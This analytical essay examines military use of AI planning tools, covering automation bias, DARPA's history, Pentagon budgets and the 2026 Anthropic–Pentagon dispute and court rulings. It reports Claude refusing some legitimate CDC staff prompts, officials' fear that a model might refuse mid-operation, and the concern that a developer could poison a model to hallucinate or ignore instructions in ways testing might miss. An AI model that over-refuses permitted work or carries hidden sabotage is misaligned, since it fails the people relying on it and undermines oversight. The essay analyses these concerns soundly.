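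If soldiers follow the same pattern, those who have recently learned a little about AI will be the most likely to rely too heavily on a system. Whitworth said in May 2025 that the number of Maven users had more than doubled since January, so most of them had used it for less than five months.

Military training may help people resist an algorithm's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who had done the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong, and adjusting for other differences between the groups, the estimates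 are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the description is true.

This is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had far more experience with AI. The study also doesn't show that the cadets' training caused the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that this training is probably not representative of the average military. Staff officers also face a harder task, because they can't see from a course of action whether the enemy will counter-attack, whereas the correct answer in the experiment was visible in a picture.

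Kahn and colleagues also studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. They report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They say it covers only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but they count 516 rounds for the cadets, who had only about 519 easier rounds with an algorithm in total. If the researchers counted all of those rounds, many participants who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

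The danger has also appeared in combat, not only in surveys. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Human failures also contributed, and the units' established practice was to favour the automated settings. A crew in that position can have the authority to hold fire but lack the time to question the system's output, or the habit of doing so.

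Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that after an accident with a rule-based system such as the Patriot, engineers can trace what went wrong. They can't do this reliably with systems trained on data, so an army may find it harder to learn from accidents with these systems.

Overruling a machine can also kill people. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that encouraged officers to distrust their software would therefore cause some disasters as well as prevent others.

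More accurate software makes the problem harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more errors from over-reliance when the automation was consistently accurate. Suppose a planning tool makes a serious error in 10 per cent of its plans and alert reviewers catch four fifths of them, so 2 per cent get through. An improved version makes serious errors in 2 per cent of plans, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch only a fifth of them. Fewer errors now get through, at 1.6 per cent, although the reviewers have much less control. If an enemy then learns to deceive the tool, and its error rate returns to 10 per cent while reviewers still catch a fifth, 8 per cent of its plans will go out with serious errors.

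### "No human hands"

Reviewers also depend on the information behind a plan, and machines may produce that too. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware cited Whitworth as saying that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, with "no human hands" involved. According to the report, he also wanted to use the system for everything, not just targeting.

The 2026 story seems to present an existing practice as a new plan. Freedberg (2025) had reported the remark about human hands for Breaking Defense in June 2025. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, says that Whitworth retired in November 2025 and that his agency was already producing such reports by then. In the 2025 account, Whitworth was describing a standard label that the agency puts around these products, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, mostly from satellite images). The label is a useful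 precaution because readers can see from it that no analyst has checked what they are looking at.

A person can still decide what to do about a machine-generated report. But a false report can make a plan wrong even if the plan has no other errors, as a misread cable could in the airlift example. For example, a colonel might approve a fuel convoy's route across a bridge that a report wrongly describes as intact. If the software copied the report's conclusion into the plan without its label, she may not know that no person has looked at the bridge. She still has full formal authority, but the facts she needs for effective control come from the system she is supposed to be checking.

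One remedy would be to keep the label in every later summary and plan. Another would be to have an analyst check the few facts a plan depends on most. For the fuel convoy, the analyst would only need to check one photograph of a bridge, which would probably take less time than reading the plan.

### Where the saved time goes

There are good reasons to expect many planners to keep effective control. Scharre says that keeping humans in the loop is not official policy, but that American officers strongly believe in it because anyone who has used AI knows it sometimes gets things wrong. Commanders also want their own intentions carried out. A general whose software keeps choosing battles he didn't want has a professional reason to object, whatever he thinks about AI safety.

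Logistics and campaign planning also tend to allow more time than air defence, where a Patriot crew with a missile apparently coming towards it does not have an hour to check. CSET describes a 72-hour cycle for planning each day's air missions. Even if AI cut this to 24 hours, a person could spend most of a working day on review. In the airlift example, the fastest plan took 3.75 days, or 90 hours. An extra hour of checks before the first aircraft left would have delayed the last delivery by about 1 per cent, which would have been worth it to catch the missing fuel reserve.

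Software can also free people to check. In his statement to Congress, Stanley recalls that before Project Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. People that tired miss things, but if software picks out the relevant minutes, a rested analyst can examine them closely. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that analysts remain responsible for validating the AI's labels.

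However, a headquarters must choose whether to use each hour it saves to act sooner, employ fewer people, or check more. The XVIII Airborne Corps showed that 20 people could do the work of 2,000, but cutting staff on that scale leaves fewer people to check decisions. At the hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people would have a combined 72 seconds of working time for each decision, compared with two hours for 2,000 people. Most of the 2,000 were never reviewers, and a headquarters doesn't need that many. But if even 180 of the saved posts went to reviewers, there would be 12 minutes for each decision.

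People are therefore most likely to keep effective control where deadlines depend on how fast ships and trucks can move, where each reviewer has few plans to check, and where reviewers can compare a plan with evidence that the software didn't produce. Regularly planning without the software also helps, because staffs can then replace a bad plan as well as reject it. Approval is more likely to become a formality when an enemy sets the pace, when commanders use the savings to work faster or cut staff, and when most users are new to the tool. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. He also thinks nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are confident that their own weapons would survive a first strike.

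A headquarters can meet the favourable conditions for one task but not another. Transcom's planners may have a week to review a cargo ship's route. But if a battle staff starts producing a new course of action every few minutes and asks whether each can be supplied, the same planners will have to answer just as quickly, even though the ship is no faster.

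## How far military demand steers AI development

The third premise of the argument is that armed forces have enough influence as customers to change the AI that others make. Military demand steers AI development if it changes what developers build, when they build it, or who builds it, compared with what would have happened if only civilians were paying. For example, if a company gives its planning agent an offline mode two years early because the Army wants one, the Army has steered the company, even if shipping lines would eventually have asked for the same thing. Simply buying the agent that shipping lines already use would not count as steering.

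### When the Pentagon was the main patron

In the 1960s, civilian demand for AI hardly existed. Most American AI research depended on the agency now called DARPA, whose computing office paid for laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, the office's early directors interpreted their military duty loosely. They looked for work that would benefit the country, including the armed forces in some way, which left researchers fairly free to choose their own problems. In the mid-1970s a new DARPA director, George Heilmeier, interpreted military usefulness more narrowly. The agency was still the largest single funder of American computer science in the mid-1980s.

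DARPA's most ambitious attempt to steer AI was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it laid out in *Strategic Computing* (1983). Over the next ten years the agency spent about $1 billion on chips, computer architecture and AI software, which it hoped to combine into machine intelligence. The planners imagined a computer that would run ten billion instructions a second and could see, hear, speak and think like a person. By 1985 DARPA was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them companies and the rest universities and government laboratories.

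DARPA was responding to competition from Japan, an American ally whose government had announced a large programme to build "fifth generation" computers. It also had a technical reason, because according to War on the Rocks, a lack of computing power was clearly what limited progress in AI.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the technology in general and let uses follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, doubted that Congress would pay for that. He had an engineer, Clinton Kelly, help define three military systems the research would make possible, one each for the Air Force, Navy and Army. These systems were partly meant to win funding, but Good Science Project reports that they also determined some of the research targets. For example, the plan called for software that could recognize 10,000 spoken words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place.

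### Three machines for three services

The Pilot's Associate was meant to be a "virtual crew member" for a fighter pilot. It consisted of five expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists had helped to write. They covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft. Each company agreed to pay half the development costs because it expected the work to help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

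In a simulated cockpit in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight, but the engineers weren't worried because they had planned on faster computers arriving around 1990. After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force began preparing the system for combat conditions. By about 1991 it was clear that the project would never be finished, although some of its components and lessons were used in later systems.

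The battle-management project was supposed to help naval commanders plan for many targets at once. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, contractors built a program called FRESH, which tracked the readiness of ships and suggested replacements when one dropped out of an operation. This was useful, but closer to logistics than to planning a battle. DARPA also paid for a language system with a vocabulary of about 4,500 words, which was ready for testing with the Navy in 1986.

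DARPA wanted to give the Army a driverless vehicle that could scout across a minefield. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes a more ambitious passage from the 1983 plan about "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. The vehicle engineers built followed about a kilometre of road in 1985, at roughly walking pace. Later versions were faster and could leave the road, but shadows and changing light interfered with their cameras. DARPA wound down the project at the end of the decade.

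Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI funding severely because he didn't think AI was the next wave. The programme that followed concentrated on supercomputers and networks. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it would be "misleading to label the undertaking a failure", because few measures suit a programme with so many different aims. The undertaking did fail as an attempt to order machine intelligence by a certain date, but it did better as a subsidy for computing.

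Much of the work outlived it, including DART, the planning tool that Transcom used in the Gulf War. Carnegie Mellon's research on parallel computers became a joint product with Intel. The university also built a series of self-driving vans, which continued the Army project's work with cameras, laser scanners and navigation sensors. Some of the university's engineers later competed in the driverless races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007. Google recruited from the leading teams when it started its driverless car project, so a programme for crossing minefields had helped to train the people who built robot taxis.

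Some of this work might have happened without DARPA. Britain and a group of American companies started their own computing programmes at about the same time, so DARPA was not the only possible source of money. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns' team had a van driving itself on an empty motorway at over 90 kilometres an hour by 1987, and carmakers supported much of the team's later work. This comparison isn't purely civilian, because Dickmanns taught at the German armed forces' university. DARPA probably brought American work on driverless vehicles forward by some years and strongly influenced who did it, but it is less clear that it changed the technology that eventually resulted. It also had this much influence at a time when few other customers wanted the technology.

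### The sums today

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for national security work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year, so even the full $200 million, paid within a year, would have been about 2 per cent of its revenue.

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget line for AI and autonomy was reportedly $13.4 billion, with most of it for drones and about $1.2 billion for software. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The table compares the military sums with that figure.

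| Military sum | Amount | Share of $725 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1.8% | 1 to 54 |
| Software within that line | $1.2 billion | 0.17% | 1 to 604 |
| Four contracts of 2025, at their maximum | $0.8 billion | 0.11% | 1 to 906 |
| AI infrastructure, requested for fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | 6.3% | 1 to 16 |

These ratios compare unlike things. The $725 billion is capital spending, mainly on data centres and the chips inside them, but it also covers computers that run ordinary websites and Amazon's warehouses, and it excludes researchers' salaries. The $13.4 billion pays largely for aircraft, boats and their engines, which the companies would not count as AI spending. The Pentagon also rents cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft under other budget lines, so part of the $725 billion serves the Pentagon. Some of the Pentagon's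 AI spending is secret. The true ratio for comparable work could easily be several times larger or smaller than the one in the table, but no plausible correction would make the Pentagon the industry's main customer again. Even if inflation has trebled its cost, the entire Strategic Computing Initiative would equal only about a day and a half of the four companies' investment.

The last row is the closest comparison because both figures are for data centres. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure to replace clusters of chips that its offices had bought separately. The plan includes regional computing centres near combatant commands and small, containerized computers for units in the field. MeriTalk describes this as a multi-year effort, so the share for any one year would be smaller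 than 6.3 per cent. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* reports $29.5 billion for supercomputers and the facilities to power them, which is probably part of the same plan.

The $46 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Senate appropriators moved about a fifth of the package into the regular defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress depends on steady increases and that "one-time infusions of cash" would not be enough.

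After the November midterm elections, Senate majority leader John Thune called passage of the reconciliation package an "open question" (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). By late that month, Defense Daily's *Coons* reported that reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expected a total defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to the roughly $1.5 trillion the administration wanted. Congress had therefore still not approved most of the money for the Pentagon's most serious attempt to become a large buyer of computing power.

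Drones dominated this budget as well. One drone programme was to get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) notes that only $1 billion of that $54.6 billion was in the regular budget. The drone money included $13.5 billion with "logistics" in its name, but this was for a network of leased sites and modular containers to keep drones supplied. Planning software was to get much less. The additional money for the Pentagon's pace-setting AI projects, which include Agent Network, came to only $500 million.

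Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military commands usually buy planning software from their operating budgets, where it competes with training and maintenance. The Iran war had drained those budgets. In June 2026 the White House issued two directives to speed up AI adoption, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated money for the software they called for. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to several commands, and he acknowledges his commercial interest. But the funding problem he describes counts against premise 3, because a customer that buys planning software with whatever is left in its operating budget has limited power over the software's developers.

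### How a small customer could still steer

A buyer with a small share of an industry's total sales can account for a large share of one product's sales. In the early 1960s, the US government bought almost every integrated circuit that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. The chips were too expensive for most civilian uses, but manufacturers learned to make them cheaply by filling these orders. If the government had waited for a mature product, civilian use would probably have come later.

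Language models are different, because civilians bought them while they were still unreliable. But a military customer might be the first to pay for an unusual feature, such as an agent that keeps planning for days without a connection. Assuming an engineer costs $500,000 a year, $200 million would employ 400 engineers for a year, which is few compared with the whole industry but plenty to finish one feature. Civilian customers may then receive the feature in an ordinary update, even if they would not have paid to develop it.

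The hope of a bigger contract can add to this. Lockheed and McDonnell paid half the cost of the Pilot's Associate because a fighter contract was coming. In 1983 DARPA offered Texas Instruments $6 million for an AI chip on condition that the company spent $6 million of its own on software. Something similar may be happening with today's defence start-ups. Lackey points out that private investors have put a great deal of money into them although they receive less than 1 per cent of Pentagon contract spending. Most of these firms need government contracts to earn the returns their investors expect. Military demand has changed who builds AI, since most of these start-ups would not exist without it. It has less influence on a company like Google, which would be in business anyway.

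The Pentagon can also offer developers things they can't get elsewhere, such as secret records of real operations and places to test machines under fire. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that the Army is opening its test ranges to more developers, who will also hear from soldiers about what works. Working with these records and ranges could steer a system towards skills it wouldn't learn from civilian data, including the deception useful in battle planning. But secrecy limits how far this effect spreads. A company can't train its public model on classified reports, because the model might repeat them to anyone, so it has to keep a separate military version. Its civilian business benefits mainly from the experience its engineers gain.

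Security clearances favour some developers over others without necessarily changing what any of them builds. In the United States, clearances generally go only to citizens and can take months, and a company also needs approved buildings and networks before its staff can see secret data. Large contractors already have cleared staff and approved facilities. A small laboratory with many foreign researchers may have the better planning system but be unable to show that it works on the relevant secret data.

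Chips and power involve much larger sums. The Department of War already has authority to make $200 billion in strategic loans, and it requested $20 billion to cover their expected cost to taxpayers. The full $200 billion is more than a quarter of what the four technology companies plan to invest in 2026. But the loans are for all kinds of industries, from mines to missile parts, so only a fraction would go to AI. The same budget request includes money for chip packaging and a fund that could invest in AI hardware.

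Military bases also have land for data centres. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reports that the House defence bill would require scrutiny of proposals to build them there. If a lack of computing power was holding a developer back, and a base could offer a site two years sooner than a civilian landlord, this would speed up AI development in general. It would have little to do with military logistics. An official who wanted to help AI companies build data centres could cite many military uses, and logistics would rarely be the most persuasive.

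### Arms race or adoption competition

The Pentagon can easily invoke foreign rivalry, and so can companies. A company that wants to avoid a safety test can argue that the delay would help China, and lawmakers may find this more convincing than an argument about the company's profits. DARPA similarly used competition with Japan to justify spending in 1983, but the threat was exaggerated, and the Japanese programme also fell well short of its goals.

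How far military demand steers AI development depends partly on the kind of rivalry between states. In an arms race, each side builds more because the other has. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that uncertainty is already driving such a race in AI weapons. Policymakers can't tell how much the technology will matter, so they may overestimate it to avoid investing too little. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will decide the next war. It values the loss from defeat at 1,000 units, and a programme that removed the danger would cost 50. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is more than the programme's cost, so the programme is worth buying. Its rival reasons in the same way, and each then treats the other's programme as evidence that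 10 per cent was too low. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments might even seek conflicts to test these weapons in.

Paul Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition". Armed forces can get much of the same AI from commercial companies, so the advantage goes to whichever learns to use it best. The aircraft carrier is a precedent. Britain's navy pioneered it, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had worked out better ways of fighting with theirs.

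In an arms race, an armed force would want models that its rivals don't have, and might pay companies to build them or might train its own. In an adoption competition, it would spend more on data, staff training and connections between systems, and would mostly use the models developers already offer. Such a competition would barely steer developers, but it could still be dangerous, because a headquarters can compete by using the same software with less review.

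Spending has grown. A briefing by the Department of Defense (2015) put funding for autonomy research at $149 million in fiscal 2015, and the $13.4 billion line for fiscal 2026 is 90 times that. But the earlier figure covers only research, and the later one includes buying the machines. A rise in one country's budget also doesn't show that the country was responding to another's spending. To establish that, researchers would need comparable Chinese figures for the same years, and much of China's military spending is secret.

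For planning and logistics, the evidence fits Scharre's account better. Transcom's staff built their wartime tools on an existing platform, and the Alaskan air mobility squadron used a model that Google sells to the public. Planning software also has to compete with flying hours for money, which would be unlikely if American leaders believed they were in an arms race over it. The proposed $46 billion is the main evidence against this account. The Department of War says the new computing centres would support a "strategic training core". If that means training its own large models, the department would again be a developer as well as a customer. It could also mean adapting commercial models to military data, which would change much less.

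### Civilian research

Military demand can also steer AI by leading governments to restrict civilian work on it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI, so a government may treat ordinary research as a military secret. Export controls already cover advanced chips. The researchers expect similar limits on software and algorithms, and warn of publication blackouts and travel restrictions on scientists who work on AI. Their chief concern is AI that chooses targets or advises on lethal force, which includes battle-planning systems such as Maven but probably not a cargo scheduler.

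Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that military programmes will absorb civilian scientists, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. A university laboratory might accept military money for a planning project and later find that it can't publish the results or work with foreign colleagues. Military funding doesn't have to work this way. Universities did much of the Strategic Computing Initiative's research and published a good deal of it, which is one reason its work on driverless vehicles could spread. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give scenarios, not counts of researchers who have changed fields or papers that governments have suppressed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by comparing what similar laboratories published before and after some of them took military contracts.

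If the restrictions came, they could either lower or raise risk. Less publication might slow the spread of dangerous abilities, and scientists who moved to military projects would no longer be speeding up civilian models. But outside researchers found much of what is known about how language models behave in a crisis, usually by testing models that anyone could buy. If the most capable planning systems were secret, the companies selling them and the officers who had requested them would be best placed to find their faults.

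## What militaries ask AI developers to change

A military customer may ask an AI developer for wider permission, fewer refusals, faster delivery or greater reliability. Permission depends on the developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model. Refusals come from the model itself, which may refuse to discuss nerve agents with an army doctor even when the contract allows it. Faster delivery means soldiers get a new model soon after the public does. A more reliable model makes fewer mistakes, and the buyer can estimate how many.

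An officer planning a fuel convoy needs wider permission if the developer's usage policy forbids combat supply. If the policy allows it but the model refuses because her request mentions an ambush, she needs a model that refuses less. If the model answers but routes the convoy over a collapsed bridge, neither change will help her, and she needs a more reliable model. These changes also take different amounts of time. A lawyer can widen the permission in an afternoon, but making a model refuse less usually takes further training, and showing that it is reliable takes time that the buyer may not want to spend.

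### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memo from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Hegseth is specific about permission and speed, but much less specific about reliability. He wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also rules out models whose ideological "tuning" makes their answers less truthful, and ordered benchmarks to measure objectivity. Developers would have to address tuning through training, because amending a contract doesn't change the model.

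Hegseth directed that the latest models reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. He also told the department's offices to share their data. Each must list what it holds, and the chief digital and AI office can direct the release of any of it to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that denies a request must justify the denial within seven days. This should help logisticians get ammunition counts that are now kept in unit spreadsheets, but it also lets a faulty or compromised system read far more data than before.

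Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to faster fielding, along with contracting rules and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth leaves "responsible AI" off the list and addresses it in a separate section, whose heading contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", though Defense One (2026) counts it among the blockers.

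The number of officers available to check plans limits how much testing fits into 30 days. To be 95 per cent confident that a planning model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one plan in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 test plans without such a mistake. A model that failed once in 1,000 plans would pass that test only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If an officer needs ten minutes to check a plan, the test takes 500 hours, so three officers would need about 21 working days, which is nearly the whole month. To test for one mistake in 10,000 plans in the same time, the department would need about 30 officers. A developer could help by giving testers the model before its public release. Waiting also carries a risk if the old model makes more mistakes than the new one.

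In the memo's best-known sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which people who work on AI safety will naturally read as a property of an AI system. The surrounding sentences are about learning speed, adoption rates and cycle times, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for agreement with the president's AI plan and with his own directives. He may only have meant that offices shouldn't wait until everyone agrees. This would be less alarming, but the offices that would no longer have to agree include those that test the software.

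### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and did not treat the company's restrictions as a security risk.

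In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which is meant to give the department's three million staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he said that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He explained, according to Fortune (2026), that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social contacts, each harmless alone, into a picture of any American's life. A model might also collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei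 presented both exceptions as based on how the models behave and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former technology executive, led the talks for the Pentagon. He thought a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations its customer may carry out. He objected to a company selling his department AI and then forbidding the department to do "Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). In emails, he called the guardrails "just not workable" and said his department doesn't distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons (The Next Web, 2026).

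The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that policy held, the two exceptions would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But policies change with officials. The law is also unclear in some cases, and the dispute was largely about who would decide them.

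### The fear of a refusal

Michael also worried that Claude might fail during an operation. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an early December discussion of what Anthropic would do if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The two sides have given "starkly different accounts" of this discussion, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

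Nobody could run a missile defence that way. But the two sides could have written an exception for missile defence into the contract, so that nobody would have to call. A general right to "all lawful uses" is a much broader remedy, although it covers emergencies that nobody foresaw.

A second episode increased the worry. Anthropic's technology reportedly had a role in the January 3, 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's view that the question "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to the use. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael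 also feared a developer could "poison" a model by training it to hallucinate on purpose or to ignore instructions.

Anthropic cannot shut Claude down once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access or alter an installed model, that the model does not change on its own, and that the company cannot see what users ask it. But the model could still refuse requests because of its training, which requires no remote access. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

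A poisoned model would have to arrive as a new version. Before approving each version, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts like those of real users and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests might miss hidden sabotage, but that is true for any company's model. The Pentagon's main protection against the danger Michael describes is therefore its own testing, which Hegseth's memo lists among the blockers. The 30-day target adds to the difficulty because each new version brings another round of the developer's training.

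### The designations and the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is indispensable.

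Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

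The Pentagon had made separate designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin blocked the government's measures in March, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the supply of AI during a war. The final rulings came in August and September.

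| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Must there be bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

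Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. The government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only its distrust, and Lin held that insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. She also said the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit alone, so that court ruled on the other designation and did not review Lin's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that training could constrain military operations even if the company never touched an installed model. The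 Pentagon could avoid new training by keeping an old version, but Katsas wrote that it can't use AI "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberately subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes.

Commentators outside the courts are also divided. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A Lawfare analysis from the week of the announcement granted that Claude raised real questions about a vendor's reliability but found serious legal problems in Hegseth's response. That seems right as a matter of policy. An army does need to know that its planning software will work, but it can test the software, keep a second supplier, or buy from someone else. Telling contractors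 to stop all business with Anthropic was unnecessary, and the government's own lawyers conceded that the order had no statutory basis.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael did not sound ready to settle when he ruled out, in October, Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026,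 *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### Was battle management in dispute?

On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company remained a supply chain risk because of its terms of service. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports him saying in the interview that the terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If these restrictions caused the break, the dispute was directly about battle planning.

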